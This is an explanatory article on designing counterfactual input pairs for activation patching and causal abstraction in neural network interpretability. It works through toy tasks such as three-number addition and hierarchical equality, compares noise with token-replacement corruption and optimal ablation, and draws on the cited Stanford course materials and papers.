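# Designing counterfactual inputs for uncovering algorithms inside neural networks

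## How paired inputs are used to test what a network computes

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks turn inputs into outputs, and one of its main experimental methods uses pairs of inputs. A researcher runs the network on an *original input* and a *counterfactual input*, copies part of the internal activity from the second run into the first, and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the copied activity affects the answer, and the way the answer changes is evidence about what that activity represents. The quality of this evidence depends heavily on the two inputs, and some researchers now treat choosing them as a skill with its own rules.

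Anyone who has a network's weights can read every number in it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that, in this sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model. They still lack the algorithm, a description short enough for a person to follow that also predicts how the network will behave when someone interferes with it.

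### Inside a language model

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. This vector starts the token's *residual stream*, and each layer of the network adds to it. Within a layer, attention heads carry information between positions, so information from "Eiffel" can reach the stream at "Tower". A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then works on each position separately. After the last layer, the network turns the stream at the final token into probabilities for the next token. CS 221M's *Review of language models*, a lecture from Stanford's spring 2026 interpretability course, uses the running example "the Eiffel Tower is in", where the next token is "Paris".

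The *activations* of part of a network are the numbers that part produces on a given input. A *site* is a place where a researcher changes activations, such as a layer at one token position or a single attention head.

### One swap, step by step

The standard teaching example comes from Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Take a network that reads three numbers and returns their sum, without ever making a mistake. Its answers alone leave open how it gets there. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two numbers, keeps the third on the side, and then combines them. Written as a *causal model*, a small explicit algorithm with named variables, the hypothesis is:

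$$S_1 = X + Y, \qquad W = Z, \qquad \text{output} = S_1 + W$$

Suppose the researcher suspects that the network keeps S1 at some site L. The test goes as follows.

1. Run the network on the original input, 1+2+3. It returns 6.
2. Run it on the counterfactual input, 4+5+6. It returns 15. Save the activation at L.
3. Run the original input again, but overwrite L with the saved activation and let the rest of the network carry on from there.
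4. Make the matching change in the causal model. With 4+5+6 as input, S1 is 9. Put that 9 into the run on 1+2+3, where W is still 3, and the output is 9+3 = 12.
5. Compare the two results.

This operation is called an *interchange intervention*, and many papers call it activation patching. In their 2023 theory paper, Geiger and colleagues propose treating the two names as synonyms, but note that some researchers also use "patching" for cruder edits.

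The output 12 is useful because it is not the right answer to either sum. If the patched network had returned 6, the activation would have carried over nothing that the output depends on. If it had returned 15, L might simply hold the finished total. To return 12, the network has to combine information from both runs, and the causal model predicted that specific combination in advance.

There is a catch in these particular numbers, however. Every number in 4+5+6 is exactly three larger than its partner in 1+2+3, so swapping any two of the three gives 12. A network that adds the *last* two numbers first, and keeps that sum at L, would return 1+11 = 12 as well. A less regular counterfactual removes the ambiguity, as simple arithmetic shows:

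| What L holds | Patched output, counterfactual 4+5+6 | Patched output, counterfactual 2+4+7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the output uses | 6 | 6 |
| First number | 9 | 7 |
| Second number | 9 | 8 |
| Third number | 9 | 10 |
| First and second, or their sum | 12 | 9 |
| First and third, or their sum | 12 | 11 |
| Second and third, or their sum | 12 | 12 |
| All three, or the total | 15 | 13 |

Both counterfactuals are perfectly good sums. With 4+5+6 the experiment has four possible outcomes for eight possibilities, and with 2+4+7 it has eight.

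In 2021, Geiger and colleagues avoided the problem with relying on one pair by requiring the network and the causal model to agree on every pair of original and counterfactual inputs. They restricted the inputs to the digits 0 to 9, which gave a thousand inputs and a million ordered pairs. If the network and the model agree on all of them, every intervention on S1 has an equivalent intervention on L. If researchers also show this for W and its own site, they can call the causal model an abstraction of the network. Researchers can't run every pair of English sentences, so for language models they have to choose which pairs to test.

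Replacing an activation with its value from a run on a second input gives a result that is much easier to interpret than deleting it, because the second run supplies a value the network actually produces. *Interventions*, another lecture from Stanford's CS 221M, illustrates this with a tiny hand-built network that returns the larger of two numbers. On the inputs 3 and 5, one internal unit has the value 2, because 5 exceeds 3 by 2, and this positive value suppresses the 3. In this network, zero means roughly that the second number isn't bigger, so setting the unit to zero stops it from suppressing the 3. The 5 is still there, and the network returns 8, which is neither input. If all the comparison units are instead copied from a run on 8 and 2, where the first number is larger, into the run on 3 and 5, the network returns 3, as expected if those units record which of the two numbers to pick.

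### Scoring a hypothesis over many pairs

Real networks seldom agree with a causal model on every pair, so researchers report a rate. *Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of pairs on which the patched network gives the output that the patched causal model predicts. Write N for the network, A for the causal model, and D for the set of pairs, each with an original input o and a counterfactual input c. Then

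$$\mathrm{IIA}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(o,c)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\,N_{L\leftarrow c}(o) = A_{S_1\leftarrow c}(o)\,\big]$$

The subscript L←c means "with the activation at L taken from the run on c", and S1←c means the same for the variable in the causal model. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 when the two outputs match and 0 when they don't. If the original and the counterfactual are always the same input, the swap does nothing and IIA is just ordinary accuracy, meaning how often the network and the causal model give the same answer. IIA is a stricter test when the inputs differ. According to a Stanford AI Lab blog post on the method, a network can have perfect accuracy on its task and still fall short on IIA because its solution, though good, differs from the one in the causal model.

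The same network and hypothesis can get very different IIA scores depending on D, the set of input pairs, which is easy to forget when reading a reported score. For example, the network described earlier adds the last two numbers first and keeps their sum at L, but a researcher might test the false hypothesis that L holds the sum of the first two. If the original numbers are x, y, z and the counterfactual ones are x′, y′, z′, the patched network returns x + y′ + z′, while the causal model predicts x′ + y′ + z. These are equal whenever the first and third numbers shift by the same amount. The false hypothesis therefore gets an IIA of 100% on a set made only of pairs like 1+2+3 and 4+5+6, but 6.7% over all million pairs of digit triples.

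In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues also applied the method beyond toy arithmetic, to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. They used a dataset full of quantifiers and negations whose labels came from a tree-shaped logical algorithm, which served as the candidate causal model. A classifier built on BERT, an early transformer, reached about 88% accuracy on the hardest split, against 46% for an LSTM, an older type of network. Geiger and colleagues used interchange interventions to test whether BERT did better because it had learned something like the tree. The results suggested that it partly had, since BERT realised some of the tree's causal structure and the LSTM showed none of it. Partial matches are typical when this method is used outside hand-built examples.

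### Where information flows, and what it is

In *causal mediation analysis*, researchers use the same swap to find which parts of the network carry the information that matters for an answer. They also use it in *causal abstraction* to identify what that information is, in terms of a stated algorithm.

CS 221M's *Causal Mediation Analysis* illustrates the first with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" and "The Tokyo Tower is in the country of". Let the log-odds be the log-probability of "France" minus the log-probability of "Japan". They are positive for the first prompt and negative for the second. The researcher picks a site, copies its activation from the Tokyo run into the Eiffel run, and measures how far the log-odds fall:

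$$\text{effect} = \text{LogOdds}(\text{Eiffel}) - \text{LogOdds}(\text{Eiffel, patched from Tokyo})$$

Repeating this for every component shows where the difference between the two towers affects the answer. If patching a component has no effect, it carries nothing relevant to this pair. If the patch moves the log-odds all the way to their value in the Tokyo run, the component carries the whole difference.

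Such a map doesn't show whether a site holds a name or an answer. Copying the vector for "Tokyo" over the vector for "Eiffel" before the first layer in effect runs the network on the other prompt, so the output is "Japan". Copying the final token's residual stream after the last layer also produces "Japan". Both sites show the full effect, although the first holds the name of a tower and the second holds the country about to be output.

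A third prompt begins to separate the two. The same lecture adds "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", then patches the tower from the Tokyo prompt and the requested attribute from the city prompt into the original. The lecture gives "Tokyo" as the completion of the patched prompt. Like the 12 in the earlier example, this is not the answer to any of the starting prompts.

Causal abstraction tests what information a site in the network holds. *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Geiger's slide deck for a Stanford course, illustrates this with two-digit addition. In its causal model, a variable C records whether the ones column produces a carry. The original input is 17+25 = 42, where 7+5 produces a carry of 1. The counterfactual is 30+47 = 77, where 0+7 produces none. Setting C in the original to its counterfactual value makes the causal model return 32, the answer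 you get by forgetting to carry. The matching patch should make the network return 32 too if the patched site holds only the carry, but 37 if it holds the ones column's whole sum. Mediation analysis would show that the site matters in either case.

Geiger and colleagues show in the theory paper that mediation is a special case of abstraction in which the causal model is a chain of three variables: input, site and output. The middle variable stands for whatever is at the site. Defining it more specifically, as "the carry" or "the sum of the first two numbers", changes a question about which site matters into a claim about what the site represents, which an experiment can refute.

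Both differ from the older method of *probing*, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to predict a property from the activations. A probe can detect information that the network never uses. In the three-number example, the activation at L may well correlate with the third number, and a probe would find it there. But if swapping L never changes the third number's contribution to the sum, the network isn't reading that number from L.

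### What "supervised" means

The causal model supplies the labels that would accompany the training examples in ordinary supervised learning. For any pair of inputs and any variable, it gives the output that the patched network should produce, so no human has to annotate whether the answer should be 12 or 32. Geiger and colleagues describe the causal model as a "source of supervision" for methods that learn where in the network a variable is located. *Supervised interpretability* is work that first states a hypothesis about the algorithm and then uses it to predict what each intervention should do.

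Researchers can use other methods, such as principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders (networks that re-express activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once), to look for structure without starting from a hypothesis. They then have to work out what the resulting features mean.

A researcher who starts from a hypothesis has to come up with it and guess where in the network to look for its variables. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, the set of possible matches between variables and sites is "astronomically large", and testing the wrong ones can miss structure that is there. A low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) may therefore mean that the hypothesized algorithm is wrong, or only that the researcher patched the wrong site.

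### The claim about design

The claim that careful counterfactual design is central to this work comes largely from Atticus Geiger, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire and the first author of both papers above. The claim has stronger and weaker versions.

Goodfire's *Stanford Guest Lectures* include a recording of the talk that Geiger gave at Stanford in fall 2025. Its last chapter, "Lookback mechanisms: a case study in designing counterfactuals", is about a study of how language models keep track of what characters in a story believe. The title is the mildest version of the claim, because it describes the study as an example of designing counterfactuals without implying that the design was indispensable.

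Geiger makes a stronger claim in the slides for his 2026 course, which end with four takeaways, including "Supervised mechanistic interpretability is powerful and effective" and "Designing counterfactuals is essential for uncovering complex algorithms". Li's undated teaching deck, *The Causal Approach to Mechanistic Interpretability*, ends with the same sentences. That deck is adapted from slides by Geiger, Callum McDougall and Jack Merullo, so the repetition is a sign that the idea is spreading through teaching material and shouldn't count as a second opinion.

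The course isn't independent evidence either, because Geiger is one of its four instructors. The CS 221M schedule gives "Designing counterfactuals" its own lecture on April 27, 2026. The slides for that lecture, CS 221M's *designing counterfactuals for causal abstraction*, conclude that constructing counterfactuals "can help us discover algorithmic primitives", which is a much weaker claim than Geiger's "essential".

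These slides contain no explicit argument that designing the pairs is "essential", so the claim depends on the experiments. The addition example gives it some support, since a false hypothesis scored perfectly on a badly chosen set of pairs. But the example also gives a reason for doubt, because a random sample from the million pairs would have quickly exposed that hypothesis, with a score of around 6.7%. Design is essential only if there are algorithms for which a true hypothesis and its false alternatives score about the same on random pairs.

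## Which pairs can tell one hypothesis from another

Random pairs quickly expose the false hypothesis about the three-number sum because three digits can add up to 28 different totals, so two hypotheses about a site seldom predict the same total by chance. When a task has only two possible answers, any two hypotheses will agree on many pairs, whatever the network is doing. A false hypothesis can then score well on random pairs, so the choice of pairs matters a lot.

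### Three criteria for a pair

The slides for CS 221M's lecture on designing counterfactuals give three criteria. Write 𝒜 for the causal model, o for the original input and c for the counterfactual. V(o) is the value of a variable V when the model runs on o, and 𝒜 with the subscript V←c is the model with V set to V(c). For a hypothesis that some site holds V, a good pair satisfies:

1. *Change the variable.* V has different values on the two inputs:
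$$V(o) \neq V(c)$$
2. *Change the output.* Swapping V changes what the causal model returns:
$$\mathcal{A}_{V\leftarrow c}(o) \neq \mathcal{A}(o)$$
3. *Rule out alternatives.* Swapping a rival variable W would give a different result:
$$\mathcal{A}_{V\leftarrow c}(o) \neq \mathcal{A}_{W\leftarrow c}(o)$$

The pair 1+2+3 and 4+5+6 passes the first two criteria but fails the third, because a site holding the sum of the last two numbers would also give 12. The pair passes all three if 2+4+7 replaces 4+5+6 as the counterfactual.

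Any pair that meets the second criterion also meets the first, because swapping V does nothing if it has the same value on both inputs. But a pair can meet the first without meeting the second. For example, suppose a model returns true only if P and Q are both true. On the input (false, true), setting P to true changes the output to true. On (false, false), setting P to true leaves the output false, so a network unaffected by the swap would still get a perfect score.

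The second criterion is also a special case of the third, where the rival hypothesis is that the site is *idle*, meaning that the output doesn't depend on it. So all three criteria require the hypothesis to predict something its rivals don't. Listing them separately is still useful because it shows what to fix first when building a pair.

An early version of the second criterion appears in the 2021 paper on natural language inference, where Geiger and colleagues call a pair of inputs "impactful" if the swap changes the causal model's output. They sampled 1,000 examples, each consisting of two sentences, and ran swaps between all of them. For each hypothesis, they then looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap gave the predicted result and at least one swap was impactful. Requiring only one impactful swap is a weak test, but it rules out a site that has no effect on the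 network's output. The largest group for any hypothesis about the LSTM was at most 2.5% of the sample, while the best hypothesis about BERT reached 38.3%.

The slides include a warning about the criteria: "this is only with respect to 𝒜!" All three formulas describe the causal model, not the network, so a researcher can check a million candidate pairs without running the network. But a pair can pass every check and still fail to separate the hypothesis from what the network really does, if that isn't among the rivals the researcher wrote down. In the third formula, W and V are variables of the same causal model. If the network follows a different algorithm with different variables, the right-hand side has to come from that algorithm's model.

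### The hierarchical equality task

CS 221M demonstrates the criteria on a task that psychologists have long used to test relational reasoning. The input is four symbols, A, B, C and D. The causal model has two intermediate variables:

$$E = (A = B), \qquad F = (C = D), \qquad \text{output} = (E = F)$$

E is true if the first two symbols are the same, and F is true if the last two are. The output is true if both pairs match or neither does.

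Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain site holds E. The lecture's original input is (1, 1, 2, 3). E is true for this input, so it has to be false for the counterfactual. F is false for the original, and the lecture keeps it false so that swapping F would change nothing. Any two pairs of unequal numbers meet both conditions, and the lecture uses (5, 8, 13, 21).

| Run | E | F | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
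| Original (1, 1, 2, 3) | true | false | false |
| Counterfactual (5, 8, 13, 21) | false | false | true |
| Original, with E from the counterfactual | false | false | true |
| Original, with F from the counterfactual | true | false | false |

The swap changes E, which meets the first criterion, and it changes the predicted output from false to true, which meets the second. Swapping F instead leaves the output false, so the pair also distinguishes E from F, which meets the third.

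In this task, changing E always changes the output, because the output only indicates whether E and F agree. The first two criteria therefore select the same pairs, and only the third can narrow the selection further.

### The final output as a rival

As the second row of the table shows, the lecture's pair can't distinguish a site that holds E from one that holds the network's final answer. The hypothesis predicts an output of true after the swap, and the counterfactual's own output is also true. Copying over the final answer would therefore give true as well, so the patched network would pass the test in either case.

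This rival hypothesis matters in any network because some site always holds the finished answer. In the Eiffel Tower example, that site was the residual stream at the final token after the last layer. A researcher who scans every layer for E will eventually patch such a site, and the patch will look like a success on the lecture's pair.

To see whether a single pair could rule out all the alternatives, we keep (1, 1, 2, 3) as the original and vary the counterfactual. E is true and F is false for the original, and the counterfactual can change either, both or neither. The entries below are the outputs that each account of the site predicts. They follow from the definition of the task and aren't in the lecture.

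| Counterfactual | What changes | Site holds E | Idle site | Site holds F | Site holds the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 5, 6) | Neither | false | false | false | false |
| (4, 4, 7, 7) | F only | false | false | true | true |
| (5, 8, 13, 21) | E only | true | false | false | true |
| (5, 8, 7, 7) | E and F | true | false | true | false |

In every row, at least one rival agrees with the hypothesis. No choice of symbols can avoid this, and the proof is short. Write E′ and F′ for the values in the counterfactual. The four predictions are then four comparisons:

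- site holds E: E′ = F
- idle site: E = F
- site holds F: E = F′
- site holds the output: E′ = F′

Each of the four values appears in exactly two of these comparisons. If all four values are true, none of the comparisons is false. Changing any single value flips the two comparisons it appears in, so the number of false comparisons changes by two or stays the same, and is therefore always even. To exclude all three rivals, a pair would have to make the hypothesis's prediction differ from all three of theirs, which requires either one or three false predictions. Both numbers are odd, so no such pair exists.

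A pair that meets the lecture's first two criteria changes E, so it rules out an idle site, but it always leaves exactly one of the other two rivals. That rival is the output if the pair keeps F the same, and F if the pair changes it. A pair that keeps E and changes F rules out both, but it can't distinguish the hypothesis from an idle site, because both predict no change in the output.

Two pairs can distinguish hypotheses that one pair can't. Suppose we pair (1, 1, 2, 3) with (5, 8, 13, 21), then with (5, 8, 7, 7). A site holding E gives true both times, and an idle site gives false both times. A site holding F gives false and then true, while a site holding the output gives true and then false. Each of the four hypotheses therefore predicts a different combination of results. The third criterion is better understood as a requirement on a set of pairs, that every rival hypothesis must fail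 on at least one of them.

### What the rivals score on a whole set

Researchers report IIA over many pairs, so the useful quantity is the score each rival hypothesis would get on the chosen set. CS 221M compares three ways of choosing pairs: sampling them at random, targeting E by sampling pairs in which it differs, and isolating E by also requiring F to stay the same. According to the slides, random pairs meet none of the criteria, targeted pairs meet the first two, and isolating pairs meet all three.

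The percentages below are plain arithmetic and don't come from the lecture. They assume that the experimenter draws each symbol uniformly from the numbers 1 to 10, and that the network does exactly what the account of the site implies. Two symbols then match with probability 1/10, so E has the same value on both inputs with probability

$$0.1^2 + 0.9^2 = 0.82$$

and the same goes for F. An idle site gives the predicted output whenever E has the same value on both inputs, and a site holding the output does so whenever F has. A site holding F gives the predicted output if E and F both change or if neither does, which has probability

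$$0.82^2 + 0.18^2 \approx 0.70$$

Restricting the set to certain pairs changes these figures a great deal:

| What the site holds | Random pairs | E changes | E changes, F stays | Half with F kept, half with F changed (E always changes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nothing the output uses | 82% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F | 70% | 18% | 0% | 50% |
| The final output | 82% | 82% | 100% | 50% |

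The scores in the first row of the table are excellent for every set of pairs, so that row alone doesn't show how the sets differ. On random pairs, even a site that does nothing scores 82%, which would look like decent support for the hypothesis if reported on its own.

Targeting E lowers the idle site's score from 82% to zero, and isolating E lowers F's score to zero, so both steps help. But isolating E also raises the final output's score from 82% to 100%. A site holding the output would fail about one random pair in five but would never fail an isolating pair, so the most carefully designed pairs are worse than random ones at ruling out this alternative.

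The last column closes the gap by adding pairs in which E and F both change. No mixture can bring the highest rival score below a third, because at least one of the three rivals agrees with the hypothesis on any given pair, so their scores add up to at least 100%. A set with equal shares of pairs that change E only, F only, and both reaches that minimum. The F-only pairs fail the lecture's first two criteria because they leave E unchanged, but they are useful as controls for checking that a swap at the site doesn't alter the output when only F has changed.

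Breaking a score down by kind of pair also helps. A site holding the output averages 82% on targeted pairs, scoring 100% where F stays the same and 0% where F changes. A researcher who saw only the average could mistake it for a noisy version of the right answer, but the two separate scores make it clear that the site doesn't hold E.

### How bad are random pairs?

The 82% depends on the number of symbols. With n symbols, E differs between two random inputs with probability 2(n−1)/n². With a hundred symbols that is about 2%, so an idle site scores 98% and a site holding F scores 96%. This is close to the case where a true hypothesis and its false alternatives score about the same on random pairs, which would make design essential. In a perfect network, about one pair in fifty would still show that the idle site does not hold E, but language models make mistakes, and a site that did hold E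 might well score below 98%.

In their theory paper, *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues use the same task with only three shapes. This gives 81 possible inputs and 6,561 ordered pairs, few enough to run them all on a network whose weights they set by hand. By simple arithmetic, an idle site would agree with the causal model on 56% of these pairs, a site holding F on 51%, and a site holding the output on 56%. The hand-built network agrees on every pair, which rules out all three rivals.

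Changing the input sampler can have the same effect. The sampler in Geiger's tutorial notebook *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)* makes four kinds of input equally likely: both pairs equal, both unequal, only the first equal, and only the second equal. If both inputs of every counterfactual pair come from this sampler, E and F behave like two independent coin tosses, and all three rivals score exactly 50%. For F and the output, this is as good as the last column of the table, and it takes a few lines of code and no targeting.

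So most of the damage in the random column occurs because two symbols rarely match by chance, and randomness itself does little harm. This weakens the case for elaborate design, at least for a task this small. But the hypothesis was still needed to identify E and F as the quantities to balance. Balancing every variable is harder when a causal model has ten of them, or when they are rarely relevant in ordinary text, so the pairs again have to be chosen carefully.

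### Rival scores in trained networks

The arithmetic assumes that a site holds exactly one thing and that the network uses it without error. The closest test on a trained network is in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a small three-layer network to solve hierarchical equality perfectly. They found the sites with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions in a layer's activations that behave most like a given variable. They write that testing the E-and-F model alone "is insufficient", because other causal models also solve the task.

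They therefore ran the same search for two alternatives. One has only E as an intermediate variable, and the other stores only the identity of the first symbol and leaves all the comparing to the last step. These are the ranges of IIA across the network sizes and site sizes they tried, taking the best of three runs each time:

| Causal model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and F | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.67 | 0.49–0.53 |
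| E only | 0.85–0.99 | 0.54–0.65 | 0.50 |
| First symbol only | 0.49–0.52 | 0.52–0.55 | 0.50–0.52 |

The high scores are meaningful because the same search did no better than chance for the first symbol, in the bottom row. A search that could make any hypothesis look good would have scored high there too. Comparing the top two rows is much less informative. In the larger network both models reach 0.99, as expected, because a network that computes E and F also computes E. The E-only model is a less complete description of the same mechanism, so it's a weak rival. None of the three is a model in which the site holds the final output.

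The fall to about 0.5 in layer 3 shows that E is no longer there in usable form, but not what, if anything, has replaced it. On balanced pairs, a site would score 0.5 whether it was idle, held F or held the output.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues also ran their search on untrained networks, which perform the task at chance. The search did not raise IIA in small networks, but when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, it raised IIA by exploiting random structure. A method that searches for its own site should therefore also score higher on the trained network than on an untrained one.

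In the 2021 study of BERT, which used a more realistic task, two hypotheses scored almost the same. The best-supported hypothesis, at 38.3%, was that BERT computes the relation between the two object noun phrases, for instance between "odd idea" in one sentence and "idea" in the other. Geiger and colleagues compared it with 22 neighbouring causal models, each of which added one word to the computation or removed one or two. None scored higher, and many scored far lower, down to 8.8%. But one neighbour, which also included the subject noun of the first sentence, reached 37.2%, a difference of 11 examples out of 1,000. The sampled pairs clearly count against most of the neighbours but are weak evidence against this one. A set of pairs built to distinguish the two models could have shown which was better supported.

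Comparisons like these only work if the competing hypotheses or methods are tested on the same pairs. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore fixes in advance which counterfactual goes with each original input, on the grounds that the counterfactual "defines the task to a large extent". Researchers still have to work out which rivals to each causal model the fixed pairs rule out.

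### Rivals that need a different pair, or a different swap

Another alternative to E, besides F and the final output, is that the site holds only the symbol A. On the lecture's pair, the intervention would then replace the first 1 with 5, giving (5, 1, 2, 3). The first two symbols no longer match, so the output becomes true, just as the E hypothesis predicts. The output also becomes true if the site holds only B, because the first two symbols of (1, 8, 2, 3) differ too.

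Running the lecture's pair in the other direction excludes both rivals, A and B. With (5, 8, 13, 21) as the original and (1, 1, 2, 3) as the counterfactual, the hypothesis predicts that E becomes true and the output becomes false. Copying only A gives (1, 8, 13, 21) and copying only B gives (5, 1, 13, 21). The first pair is unequal in both, so the output stays true. A swap that should *create* equality is a stricter test than one that should destroy it, because changing one symbol easily breaks a match, but creating one takes the right symbol in the right place. A researcher applying the three criteria would notice this only if A and B were on the list of rivals from the start.

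Another rival hypothesis is that the site holds both A and B and the network compares them later. Copying the site would then bring over both symbols from the counterfactual, and whether they match is the counterfactual's value of E. For all original and counterfactual inputs, this hypothesis makes the same prediction as the hypothesis that the site holds E, so no set of pairs can separate the two as long as the experimenter swaps the whole site.

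Geiger, Wu and colleagues dealt with this by swapping less. They found the directions that behave like E, then searched within them for a smaller part that carries only the first symbol. Such a part should exist if the site stored two separate symbols. On hierarchical equality, the search reached an IIA of 0.50 or 0.51, no better than guessing, so the network seems to have kept the relation and discarded the symbols.

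The same check had the opposite result on language. They trained BERT on sentence pairs that differ by a single word, such as "taxi" in one sentence and "car" in the other, and hypothesized that a site holds the entailment relation between the two words. This hypothesis reached an IIA of 1.00 at layer 9. They then searched for a smaller part of the site that carries just one of the words, and reached an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. The apparent representation of entailment was therefore, to a close approximation, separate representations of the two words.

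## Ways of making the counterfactual input

After deciding what a pair of inputs has to distinguish, a researcher must write the counterfactual or find another source for the activation that gets copied in. Researchers have used random noise, zeros, averages, unrelated text and sentences with a single name changed. These choices can lead to different conclusions about the same network because each removes different information.

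### What to put at the site

Suppose a researcher wants to know what one attention head contributes when a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in". The head's activation has to be replaced with something, and the usual candidates are these:

| Replacement for the head's activation | What it removes | What it keeps | What a changed output can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the head produced | Nothing | The network needed the head, or it can't handle a zero there |
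| Average over many prompts | Whatever is specific to this prompt | Whatever prompts have in common | The network needed something specific, or the average is an odd value |
| Value from a random other prompt | Whatever is specific to this prompt | Whatever the two prompts happen to share | The network needed something specific, or the other prompt's content misled it |
| Value from the same prompt with noise added to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower" | Most of the information about the tower | The rest of the sentence | The head depends on the tower, or on damage done by the noise |
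| Value from "The Colosseum is in" | Which landmark it is | The grammar and the question | The head carries something that differs between the two landmarks |

Zeros and averages can be values that the network never produces. For example, if a head outputs +1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the other half, its average is 0, which it never outputs. A zero can also have a meaning of its own, as in the small network that returned 8 for 3 and 5.

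A random other prompt avoids this problem because the network computed the value itself. But the topic, grammar and answer all change at once, so an effect doesn't show which of them the head was carrying. A minimal edit, such as replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, narrows this down and gives a specific wrong answer to look for. If the output changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the network has used the copied information, whereas a change to gibberish may mean that the intervention broke something. Even this edit changes more than one fact, because the two landmarks differ in name, country and age as well as city.

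### Noise and token replacement compared

In 2020, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues used paired sentences in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues instead added random noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "Eiffel Tower" in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The noise disrupted the model's answer, and they then restored the original activations in one part of the network at a time to see which ones recovered it. They concluded that the model retrieves facts mainly in its middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Noise is convenient because it works on any prompt and doesn't require a matching second prompt.

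This procedure reverses the swap used in the earlier examples. The network runs on the damaged prompt, but one component's activation is taken from a run on the intact prompt. The component is important if swapping in its activation restores the correct answer.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested whether noise and token replacement identify the same components. They ran GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual recall prompts, where the prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens but different answers. They corrupted each prompt either by adding noise, at three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings, or by replacing its subject with the other subject in the pair. They then restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, as Meng and colleagues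 had reported, but the peak was barely visible with token replacement. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

Zhang and Nanda also compared the methods on indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", and the right answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already identified a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, including "name mover" heads that copy a name to the output, "duplicate token" heads that detect a repeated name, and "S-inhibition" heads that reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", either by adding noise or by changing it to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They counted a head as detected if restoring its original output had an effect more than two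 standard deviations from the average.

When effects were measured on the probability of the right name, token replacement detected one of the three name movers, neither of the two duplicate token heads and three of the four S-inhibition heads. Noise detected no name movers, one duplicate token head and two S-inhibition heads. Both methods missed much of the circuit. Noise also made one duplicate token head appear to hurt performance, although the earlier study had found that it helps.

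Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into states it never reaches on ordinary text. On intact prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After token replacement, they behave the same way with the two names' roles reversed. After noise, they split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. This isn't conclusive, because a network in a normal state might also split its attention if it lacked information about which name was repeated. Restoring the S-inhibition heads gives better evidence. On a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the intact run, this brought the preference for the right name back to 1.04 after token replacement but only to 0.49 after noise. The noise must therefore have disrupted something else that restoring these heads doesn't fix.

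Noise does not always exaggerate how concentrated an effect is. On addition and subtraction problems given to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, token replacement produced the sharper concentration, by up to a factor of four. For multiplication, the two methods nearly matched. A sharp peak also doesn't prove that the location is correct, since nobody knows the true location for factual recall. Zhang and Nanda call their explanation tentative, and they don't claim that findings made with noise are illusory. They recommend token replacement whenever a suitable replacement exists, and noise otherwise.

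Which names are replaced also matters. When Zhang and Nanda left the second "John" alone and changed the first two names to random ones, almost every combination of method and measure detected all three name movers, but none detected the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name shows where the network computes which name to pick, while putting new names in the same positions shows where it handles the names themselves.

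A strong edit can also hide components. Some heads in the IOI circuit make the right answer less likely, so restoring one should lower that answer's probability. But after the second "John" becomes "Mary", the probability of the original answer is already about 0.03 and can't fall much further. Measuring probability therefore missed one such head. Measuring the difference between the two names' logits, the scores from which the network calculates probabilities, detected it because that difference can keep falling.

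### Optimal ablation

Researchers often use these replacements to measure how much a network needs a component. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) argue that most replacements measure this poorly because they combine *deletion*, the loss of information about the current input, with *spoofing*, the insertion of misleading information. Spoofing may cause the network to treat the input as a different one, or it may give the network conflicting information and cause behavior that training never shaped.

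To reduce spoofing, they replace the component with whichever constant does the least harm. Write N for the network, L for the site, and N with the subscript L←a for the network with L fixed at a. The optimal constant is

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\ell\big(N_{L\leftarrow a}(x),\, N(x)\big)\,\big]$$

where ℓ measures how far the output departs from that of the intact network. A gradient-based search finds this constant approximately, usually starting from the average activation. No replacement chosen without regard to the input can do less damage on average. Zero and the mean are constants themselves, and resampling picks a constant at random, so its expected damage is an average that can't be lower than the damage from the best constant.

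On IOI in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling from a random prompt, and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from zero ablation therefore has little to do with how much the network needed the component's information. Optimal ablation did 88.9% as much damage as counterfactual prompts with new names, so a well-matched prompt came close to the optimum. These prompts also ranked the components in a similar order to optimal ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

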